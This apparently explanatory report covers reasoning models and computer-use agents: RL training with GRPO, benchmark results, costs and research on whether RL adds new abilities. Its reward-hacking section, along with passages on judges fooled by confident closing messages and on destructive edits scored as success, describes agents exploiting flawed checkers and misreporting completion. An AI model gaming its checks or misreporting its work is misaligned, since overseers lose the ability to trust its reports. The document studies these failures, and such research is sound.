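# Reasoning models and browser agents: evidence on automating complex tasks, and forecasts of their progress

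## Reasoning models and computer-use agents

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers or acts. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A browser agent does this only on the web. Different companies released the two technologies to the public within six weeks of each other in autumn 2024, and they have since largely merged. Researchers study both because much paid work consists of long sequences of steps at a computer, and people disagree about how much of it these systems can take over and how long their rapid improvement will last.

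### Written-out reasoning, and two ways to spend compute

A language model is a program that receives text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, described the usual training process in an early 2025 essay. The model first picks up broad knowledge from a large and varied collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Post-training then makes it useful to users. Adding computing power, or compute, to either stage generally gives a better model.

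Developers can also use more compute later, each time the model answers. Every token takes computation to produce, so a model that writes three pages of reasoning before answering uses far more than one that answers immediately. The simplest way to get this reasoning is to tell the model to think step by step. This helped the original GPT-4, but Epoch AI describes sharply diminishing returns as the chains of reasoning grew longer. After reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers, models began to produce long chains of reasoning that did improve their results. In RL, a model tries tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely.

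OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, contains the figures that made the case to most people. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. The trained model was the same in all three cases. o1's score on this exam therefore depends on how much computation is used per problem, and the same caution applies to almost every figure published about a reasoning model since.

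Current products let customers choose the level of effort. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison ran his usual test, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, at three effort settings. The drawings cost 11.55, 17.70 and 88.71 cents (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), a nearly eightfold range for the same model and request. A developer pays for training once and spreads that cost over all its customers, but extra thinking adds to the cost of each request.

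### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces output for someone to read. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model outputs, and tracks the state of the work. It repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is over.

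OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists submitting expenses among the agent's uses. An employee might ask an agent to claim back the cost of a train ticket using a receipt in her email. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with her instruction. The model writes its reasoning (the receipt is probably in the inbox, so open that first) and then an action, such as a click at a particular point. The harness performs the click and takes another screenshot, which now shows the inbox. Over the next few dozen rounds, the agent finds the receipt, saves it, opens the company's expenses site, and types in the date and the amount. If the site rejects the date because the month must come first, the error message appears in the next screenshot, and the model works out what went wrong and types the date again.

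Each part of this loop can fail in its own way. A model has to convert "the Submit button" into a position on the screen, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training Claude to count how many pixels it needs to move the cursor vertically or horizontally. Without that skill, the model had difficulty giving mouse commands. The model also receives separate screenshots rather than continuous video, which the same post compares to a flipbook, so it can miss anything that appears only briefly. If the expenses site shows "saved as draft" for only a second, the agent may well report that it has submitted the claim.

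The harness can also affect a score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the same model scored 74.0% with a new setting that let it receive screenshots at their original resolution.

"Computer use" now often means a mixture of clicking and other methods. ChatGPT agent, for example, had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line and direct connections to some other programs, and could choose whichever suited each step.

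### From o1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and presented it mainly through its results on exams and programming contests. On 22 October, Anthropic released computer use in public beta alongside a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and its comparison of coding scores listed "reasoning models" such as o1-preview as a separate class of competitor. Anthropic supplied only the model, so customers had to provide the computer it would control, as Willison noted that day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024).

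Reasoning models and computer-use agents were first combined in January 2025, in OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), Operator ran on a model that combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained by RL. The model wrote out its reasoning before each action, and its success rate rose when OpenAI allowed it more steps. An agent can therefore use extra compute by thinking longer at each step or by taking more steps.

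Anthropic followed on 24 February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it introduced as the first hybrid reasoning model and offered with computer use. In a chart published with the model's extended-thinking feature, its lead over its predecessor on desktop tasks was small when few steps were allowed and widened as the limit rose. This is roughly what one would expect if better reasoning helps an agent most in recovering from mistakes and keeping to a plan. However, the newer model had also had more training as an agent, and the effects of reasoning and training cannot be separated from the chart.

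OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, combining Operator with deep research, its tool for long research reports. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* places the underlying model in the same family as o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), describing it as a mainline reasoning model and its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use.

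That last step changed the kind of model used as a computer-use agent. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of desktop agents, separates specialised models, trained only to operate computers, from general models on its results page. Operator's model was close to the specialised kind, whereas GPT-5.4 is a general model. GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in the repaired version of the test, compared with 72.4% for people. In October 2024, Claude had completed 14.9% on the original version.

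By September 2026, computer use had become the selling point. Forlini's report of 3 September, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), opened with the model's ability to use the customer's computer. GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November.

Epoch AI's essay predicted that reliable computer-control agents would arrive significantly later than good reasoning models, because RL works best where answers are easy to check. Good reasoning models did come first. Whether reliable computer-control agents have now arrived depends a good deal on how one defines "reliable".

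### What it takes to automate a task

An AI system automates a complex task, in the sense that matters to an employer, when it finishes the whole task, meets a professional standard, is reliable enough to work without supervision, and has an acceptable cost. A system can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others, and published results often cover only one or two.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to the original test. This score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it is not the percentage of tasks the model completed. For example, an expense claim with every box filled in but no receipt attached might earn most of the marks, even though an accounts department would reject it.

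Whether work meets a professional standard is a matter of judgement, so professionals usually have to assess it. On GDPval, a set of work products from 44 occupations, GPT-5.4's output equalled or beat that of professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. However, OpenAI describes the tasks as well specified, which means someone had already worked out what needed to be done, a considerable part of the work in many occupations.

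An employer can leave an agent unsupervised only if it is reliable, and small differences in the success rate have large effects over many tasks. An agent that gets 90% of expense claims right has about a 12% chance of getting twenty in a row right (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99%, the chance is about 82%. OpenAI published a few repeated trials of Operator's model. The model put a shopping list into a to-do application in ten attempts out of ten, but found a suitable house on a property site in only three out of ten. When asked to find a concert hall in London, it succeeded in eight attempts out of ten if the request included hints about the site's filters and exact hours, and in three out of ten if the wording was looser. Ten attempts are too few to measure any of these rates precisely, but such a large gap between two phrasings of the same request is a reason to be cautious about any single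 percentage.

The early products were designed to work under supervision. Operator's model asked the user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email, and it required the user to watch on sensitive sites. ChatGPT agent also asked permission before any consequential action. In the expenses example, it would stop at the Submit button, which is sensible but means the employee has to be there. GPT-6 Astra does more without the user. It fills routine gaps with assumptions and continues if nobody answers a question, but it still waits for the user on consequential decisions.

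Cost includes the model's fee and the time of anyone who has to check its work. The fee has been falling quickly. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Lower prices explain only part of the saving. By Willison's figures, the price of ordinary input and output fell by a fifth, and that of cached input (text the model has already processed) fell by 60%. Even a job made up entirely of cached input would therefore have cost 40% as much as before if it used the same number of tokens. The rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

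No single kind of evidence tests this whole definition. Training experiments can show whether RL gives a model new abilities, but they mostly use problems with checkable answers and bear on automation only indirectly. Benchmarks are good at showing whether a system reached a defined end state, but they are weaker at measuring professional quality and often leave out cost. Measurements of task length rate an AI by how long its tasks take a skilled person. The usual figure is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and few employers would let an agent work unsupervised at that success rate.

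Trials on real work come closest to testing quality and total cost together, although people are usually there to guide and correct the system. Records of everyday use show what customers think is worth paying for, but often not whether the results were good. Forecasts and fitted curves have the same limits as the data they are based on. A steep rise in benchmark scores is evidence about future benchmark scores, but a further argument is needed to support the expense claim.

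### Three meanings of "plateau"

People who say AI has plateaued, or soon will, may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Sometimes they mean that a benchmark has saturated, which happens when the best systems score so high that the test can no longer be used to compare them. This is common. In September 2024 OpenAI already considered two standard mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, useless for comparing the best models. Two years later GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar environments, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 17.8%. Scores on these two tests can barely rise further, even if the models keep improving. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, up from its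 predecessor's 18.1%. Scores can also reach their limit below 100%, since some benchmarks contain faulty tasks that no system could pass.

Falling returns to compute are a different matter. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rises fairly smoothly with compute, both in training and at the time of answering, but the compute axis is logarithmic. Over such a range the relation is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

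so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. If the first ten-point gain means going from 1 unit of compute to 10, the next takes 100 units and the one after that 1,000. Each point costs more than the last, and in this sense returns to compute were falling from the day reasoning models appeared.

Yet falling returns need not slow progress. If developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, the formula gives the same gain every year. A better method can also change how performance improves with compute, as RL did when asking GPT-4 to think longer no longer improved its results. Progress slows if growth in compute falters and better methods don't make up for it. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how likely that combination is.

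A plateau, strictly defined, is a lasting slowdown in the improvement of AI systems' capabilities. To establish one, a researcher would need to compare several generations of models, using similar harnesses and spending, on tests where scores are still well below the maximum. A rising score would not rule out a plateau, because scores can rise without the model becoming more capable. A screenshot setting alone raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by nine points.

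A real slowdown might also be uneven. Epoch AI's example of a hard case is video editing. Instructions for the software are easy to find, but the judgement behind a good cut is mostly not written down, and feedback on it is slow and expensive. Models could stall on such work while still improving at mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

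## How reinforcement learning trains these models

If a program can check a model's answer, the result can serve as the score in reinforcement learning. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. For a mathematics problem, the program usually compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to grade the working or write a solution for the model to copy. But the score contains little information, because the model receives only a single 1 or 0 for several pages of reasoning, or for what may be several hundred clicks when it operates a computer.

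### GRPO, step by step

Many developers use these scores to train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" is the model, viewed as a set of probabilities for each possible next token given all the text so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, which changes these probabilities.

A round of GRPO starts with one question. The model answers it several times, say eight, and the answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Each complete attempt is a rollout. A program scores the rollouts, and the method computes an "advantage" for each one from its reward r:

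Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then somewhat raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

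Subtracting the mean makes the score relative to what the model can already do. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each would have received +0.38, and the wrong one would have received −2.65. If all eight had been right or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this gives extra weight to questions on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With one right answer in eight, the division triples that answer's advantage, from 0.875 to 2.65. With four right answers in eight, it only doubles the advantage of each, from 0.5 to 1. The extra weight helps if the rare success shows the model something new but hurts if the success was a fluke.

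The update itself needs a brake. Generating answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from the same batch, and the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO tracks this movement, token by token, with a ratio:

ρ = (probability of the token under the current model) / (its probability when the model wrote it)

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the full quantity that training tries to maximise. In words and symbols, it is

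average over rollouts and tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D_KL

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.30, the ratio reaches its upper limit of 1.2 once training has raised that probability to 0.36. Raising it further doesn't increase the objective in that batch. The last term, D_KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A popular variant called DAPO drops this penalty and allows more room for increases in probability than for decreases.

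GRPO is a simpler method derived from PPO. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each point of a rollout how much reward will follow, and it credits the rollout for doing better than predicted. GRPO compares each rollout with the average reward of its group instead, so it doesn't need the second network. This works well for a single answer to a mathematics problem but is less suited to a long task on a computer.

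### One reward for fifty steps

In the expense-claim example, a rollout is one complete run of the agent loop, scored only at the end, when a program checks whether the claim is there and correct. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training system from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, allowed at most 50 rounds of looking and acting per rollout. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team, allowed 100. Real workflows can be longer. According to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), its tasks took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls each, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld.

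The credit assignment problem is working out which of an agent's steps earned the reward. GRPO does not really solve it, since it gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent makes 39 good moves and then types the wrong date, training makes all 40 moves less likely.

The method can still work because it compares many rollouts. Suppose two of eight attempts at the claim succeed, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The agent pointlessly opens the calendar in one of the successes and three of the failures. Ignoring differences in length, the pushes on that step add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero, so training barely changes how likely the step is. The agent searches the inbox for "receipt" in both successes and only two failures. The pushes on the search add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, so it becomes more likely. Useful steps become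 more likely because they appear in a larger share of successes than of failures. But eight rollouts are a small sample. The agent might open the calendar in both successes by luck, and longer rollouts leave more room for such coincidences without adding any rewards.

A value model could in principle help here, because its estimate of the agent's chance of success would drop when the agent typed the date. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a value model to train its agent UI-TARS-2. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes early comparisons in which PPO earned higher and steadier rewards than GRPO. However, the value model's predictions at first often ran opposite to the rewards the agent received, and ByteDance had to train it separately before using it to guide the agent. Later systems have mostly kept the group comparison. Lv and colleagues used GRPO, Wang and colleagues used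 a close relative called GSPO that applies the ratio to a whole rollout at once, and both reported large gains. ByteDance's comparison comes from one model and one set of tasks, so it probably does not settle which method is better.

Screenshots also take up much of the text and images a model can handle at once. Wang and colleagues calculate that a 100-step rollout can reach about 200,000 tokens, against a limit of 144,000 in their set-up. They cut each rollout into overlapping slices, replace the older screenshots in each slice with a short placeholder, and give every slice the full final reward. Lv and colleagues keep a moving window of recent screenshots, and its size affects how often the agent succeeds. They asked an agent to save all the open blog articles as PDFs named after their titles, eight times at each setting. It succeeded seven times with a window of five screenshots. It failed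 every time with a window of one, because it did not retain the instruction about names, and every time with eight or fifteen, because the old screenshots led it into loops. This was a single task, but windows of three to five also did best on OSWorld as a whole.

### Simulated websites and checking programs

A developer needs only a line of text and an answer to train a model on a mathematics problem, but training it on the expense claim requires an inbox with a receipt in it, an expenses site, and a way to restore both to their exact starting state before each new attempt. Live websites are unsuitable because they require logins, limit the rate of requests, and the developer cannot reset them.

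Wang and colleagues therefore had AI agents build imitations. One agent researches a real product and writes a specification, another programs the imitation, and a third clicks every button and reports faults until no important ones remain. The agents built 94 mock web applications, such as email, team chat and online shops, which the researchers combined with 16 ordinary desktop programs. The training software can set each mock application's starting state, read its current state and reset it. Hundreds of rollouts can share one mock email service, with each rollout's messages kept separate.

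AI agents also write a checking program for each task. A "generator" agent prepares one copy of the environment in its starting state and another in the state it should be in after the task is done correctly. A separate "discriminator" agent writes the checking program. It is given the task description and both copies but not the generator's code, because an agent that wrote both halves would tend to test whether its own procedure had run. The two agents must agree within five rounds on a program that gives the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. Other language models then vote on whether each task is clear and sound, and a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempts it. The voting removed about 3,100 tasks and the attempts another 1,278, leaving 32,112.

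Many of these programs award partial credit. A checker for the expense claim might give a quarter of the marks each for the date, the amount, the category and the attached receipt. The model can then learn from failed attempts, because some score higher than others. But because of GRPO's division, if six attempts score 0.25 and two score 0.5, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if the better two had completed the task. Half-completing the task can therefore count for as much as finishing it, until a rollout in the group finishes.

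Lv and colleagues estimate that writing tasks this way costs about one dollar per accepted task. Most of the expense comes from running the tasks. In their main training run, each update used eight rollouts of each of 32 tasks. An average rollout took nine minutes, and they ran up to 600 simulated desktops at once, alongside 64 high-end graphics processors. Each update took about eleven minutes, so the full schedule of 1,000 updates would take nearly eight days.

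The choice of simulated desktop affects the cost of training. OSWorld's own version runs as a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. In *CUA-Lite*, an open platform for training such agents, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it as a container, which shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. This cut memory per desktop from 3.8 to 0.6 gigabytes, so 600 desktops need 360 gigabytes instead of roughly 2,300. The team tested 13 models on both versions, and the scores differed by 2.7 points on average, so the container seems to be a fair substitute.

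### How much the documented systems improved

The large American developers publish little about how they train their agents, so the best evidence comes from four mostly Chinese efforts.

UI-TARS-2 learned first from tutorials and human demonstrations, some by people who spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. ByteDance then used RL on several thousand virtual machines to train separate versions on information-seeking questions, general tasks on 690 websites, and browser games, and averaged the versions' parameters to make one agent. Lv and colleagues trained small open models with eight or nine billion parameters on automatically generated desktop tasks. Wang and colleagues trained two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on 10,858 of their tasks, after first training them to imitate Claude's successful attempts. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, which also took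 part in *CUA-Gym*, applied a similar recipe at a much larger scale, with about 40,000 tasks and access to nearly 100,000 virtual processor cores.

| System | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | What "before" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 | Same model after imitation, before RL |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.6 | 73.3 | Same model after imitation, before RL |
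| Lv and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld | 43.9 | 68.7 | Model as released |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller model | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | 62.1 | Model as released |
| Wang and colleagues, larger model | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2 | 72.6 | Model as released |
| *Qwen-CUA* | Developers' own held-out tasks | 73.4 | 77.0 | Same model before the last RL stage |

All the scores rose, by 4 to 25 points, but the rows measure different things. The UI-TARS-2 and Qwen-CUA rows best isolate what a stage of RL adds, because the "before" model had already had the rest of its training. Their gains are the smaller ones. After all its training, Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.7. That larger gap also reflects new demonstrations and several earlier cycles of training, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

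The effects of the two stages can be separated for the smaller of the models that Wang and colleagues trained. The warm-up left it at about 53%, slightly below where it started, so RL appears to account for the whole improvement. Because of the cost, they ran each of their largest experiments only once, and a second run might have scored a few points higher or lower.

The large gain that Lv and colleagues report needs careful interpretation, mainly because the training tasks use the same ten application areas as the test. They found near-duplicates of test tasks in only 0.19% of the training set they examined, but an agent that has practised for days in LibreOffice ought to do better on a test that uses it heavily. The untrained model's score is also uncertain. Their main comparison uses a published figure of 41.8%, their own component tests put it at 43.9%, and Zhou and colleagues measured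 38.6% with another harness and the model's reasoning switched off. These differences are small compared with the rise to a final score of 68.7%.

Results on unfamiliar software are better evidence of general skill, and they are mixed. The two models from *CUA-Gym* gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified but only 3.7 and 2.0 on WebArena, a browser test whose sites did not appear in training. UI-TARS-2 did better, gaining 4.5 points on desktop tasks and 8.7 on phone tasks after training mostly in browsers.

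Plain imitation can produce larger gains than any of these. Zhou and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy successful rollouts by GPT-5.5. With reasoning on in both cases, its score rose from 27.1% to 44.8% on desktop tasks and from 14.8% to 60.0% in the browser. But the model started out weak, and imitation requires a better model to copy, which the developers of the best model don't have. The checking programs helped here too, by identifying which of GPT-5.5's rollouts were worth copying. These scores don't show whether RL gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do.

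RL also changed how the agents worked in ways nobody had asked for. The smaller *CUA-Gym* model began issuing several actions at a time, such as opening a menu, choosing "Export" and then choosing "PDF", without waiting for a screenshot between them. Its rollouts became 33 to 45% shorter with no loss of success. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, because attempts that ran out of steps scored worse. UI-TARS-2 wrote less reasoning before each action as training went on, whereas RL on mathematics tends to make reasoning longer. ByteDance says this is because an agent makes progress mainly by trying things and looking at the result.

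### Tasks that no attempt solves

The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, unless there is partial credit. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task, a group of eight rollouts contains a success less than 8% of the time, so about 92% of the computing time is wasted.

Long tasks easily run into this problem. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right and cannot recover from a mistake would finish a 30-step task about 55% of the time, but a 318-step task only about once in 600 attempts. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so these success rates are too low, but they show why a method that works on short tasks may barely get started on long ones.

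Developers have several ways round this. Lv and colleagues keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on every task and choose tasks with a weight of

w = exp(−(success rate − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, and one it never solves has a weight of 0.14. Without this weighting, the final score was 63.7% instead of 68.7%. The researchers also look for the point where a failed rollout first went wrong and turn the stages of the task into separate, easier tasks. Finding the receipt and saving it could become one task, and filling in the form another. *Qwen-CUA* similarly divides long workflows into phases and saves the correct state at the end of each, so that a rollout can begin from there. For specialised software such as the 3D modelling program Blender, its developers collected human demonstrations, reasoning that an agent would rarely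 discover the right procedure by trial and error.

All of these depend on someone or something already being able to do the task, or at least its parts. The *CUA-Gym* filter, for example, discards tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solved. This is sensible because many such tasks are broken, but it also removes any valid tasks that are too hard for Claude. A developer would most want those tasks in order to surpass the current best models.

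### Outcomes that no program can check

A program can check that an email went to the right person with the right attachment, but it can't easily check whether the email was tactful. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses programs for scoring wherever possible, but a language model judges 11.53% of the total score, on matters such as whether an edited image looks as it should.

ByteDance's general website tasks had no reference answers, so it trained UI-TARS-2 to judge attempts at them, including its own, from the full text of each attempt and the last five screenshots. On 300 human-labelled attempts, the judge had an F1 score of 83.8, where 100 would mean that it found every success and accepted no failures. It accepted failures fairly often. Training still worked, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that this is because failed attempts contain many correct steps that are worth rewarding. This is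 plausible if the judge's mistakes are more or less random. But if the judge consistently accepts failed attempts for the same reason, such as a confident closing message, the agent will learn to produce that feature.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their programs, which check only the final state, cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. For example, an agent that deleted the employee's earlier claims and retyped them all would get full marks. The imitation websites also leave out logins, slow connections and most kinds of server failure, so an agent trained on them gets no practice at handling them.

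### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes an example that its auditors looked for. The agent is supposed to find the shortest walking route, but the checker tests only the places along it, so a driving route through the same places would pass.

Such a flaw does more damage in RL than in a test, because training reinforces behavior that exploits it. The advantage formula doesn't distinguish honest successes from dishonest ones. Suppose seven rollouts attempt a hard task honestly and fail, and the eighth happens to find a loophole. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and every step that led to the loophole becomes more likely. The loophole then turns up more often in later groups. Hard tasks are the most vulnerable, because they produce few honest successes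 to compete with the loophole.

Lv and colleagues asked experts to review 160 rollouts, and the experts agreed with the checking programs in 82.5% of cases. The programs passed 111 rollouts, but the experts judged 11 of those to be failures, so about one reward in ten was undeserved. The programs also rejected 17 of the 117 rollouts that the experts accepted. These errors don't necessarily mean that the agent had learned to exploit the checkers, but they are common enough to give an agent many opportunities to do so.

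The main defence is to write better checkers. Wang and colleagues scan every checking program for forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding marks because a file exists without checking its contents, or returning a fixed high score. They also compare the program's result with a model's assessment of the final screen, and send the task back for repair when the two repeatedly differ. They say this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

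It is harder to tell whether the finished agents cheated much. ByteDance inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of cheating. *CUA-Gym* has a better check, the score on OSWorld-Verified, which uses its own checkers. The smaller model's score on this test rose along with its training reward. If the model had mainly learned to fool the generated checkers, its reward should have risen while its score stayed flat. This makes widespread cheating unlikely, but it cannot rule out tricks that work on both sets of checkers. A model that has learned such tricks in training may also use them when researchers measure its abilities.

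## Training experiments on gains and limits

Forecasts depend partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable. If RL adds only reliability, the gains will end once the model almost always succeeds at tasks where it used to succeed occasionally. Researchers have studied this mainly with small open models on mathematics and code, because the experiments require the model from before RL (the base model) and hundreds of attempts at every problem.

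### One attempt and a hundred

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so its pass@100 on that problem is about 87%. A test's pass@100 is the average over its problems.

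That average can rise even as the model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt, and that after RL it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%. But with nine attempts per problem, the base model is slightly ahead, at 61% against 60%, and with a hundred it solves practically all ten while the trained model solves only six.

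Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every test, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook two RL models known for strong AIME scores, despite the RL models' initial lead of nearly 30 points. The same reversal occurred for code and for questions about images.

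A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by luck. This is hardly a concern for code, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests. For mathematics, the researchers read the working on the hardest problems that the models solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five out of six for the base model and four out of six for the trained one. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think that the base model was guessing more than the trained one.

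Two further results support the same conclusion. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them itself. As RL training continued, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. Distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's written reasoning, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

For most users, the gain at k = 1 matters most. An employee filing an expense claim needs one good draft, and a hundred drafts with two good ones among them are no use unless something can pick out the good ones. So RL has made models more useful whether or not Yue and colleagues are right about its limits. Their evidence on how far RL can go is narrow, because the RL models came from public training runs on questions with a single short answer. They suggest that models might get past the limit through longer training or repeated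 interaction with an environment, which computer-use agents get.

### Getting past the base model

A model may be able to do every step of a problem but still have almost no chance of solving it. If it gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), and most sets of 128 attempts would contain no success. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 16.8%, and eight attempts will usually include a success.

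To test this arithmetic, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, generated problems in four unfamiliar systems of algebra, so that a model could not have memorised the answers in pre-training. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems with one operation each, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five. The trained models solved some of the longer problems at least one time in eight, where the base models had practically never solved them. The success rate on whole problems tracked the product of the rates on the separate operations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

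Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on definition, but for long tasks, an agent becomes able to do the job when each step becomes more reliable. A base model with a 0.24% chance of solving the problem would almost certainly solve it within 2,000 attempts, so one can say that it already had the ability. That description stops making sense for longer problems. With twenty steps at a 30% success rate each, the model would need about 29 billion attempts per success, compared with about 1,250 at 70%. Computer-use tasks are longer still. In the earlier example of a 318-step task, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% would take the agent from one success in 600 attempts to one in five.

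The same training also made the models worse at some problems, including a few single-step ones. RL maximises the average reward, which can rise even as particular skills decline.

Problems that the model never solves are a separate difficulty, because a group of rollouts that all fail gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is why ordinary RL stays within the base model's range. Their remedy has three stages:

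1. The model gets 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which ones it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher supplies worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of what the model can do, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO then trains the model on problems chosen so that many are hard but enough of them still produce some successes.

The researchers ran three rounds of this on five models with seven or eight billion parameters. Averaged over three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL on the same models lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the comparison changes two things at once because the curriculum also brings in a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a teacher widens the range of problems a model can solve. The new finding is that sixty worked solutions were enough. Almost any developer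 could buy that many cheaply, although the developer of the best model would have to get them from human experts or another source.

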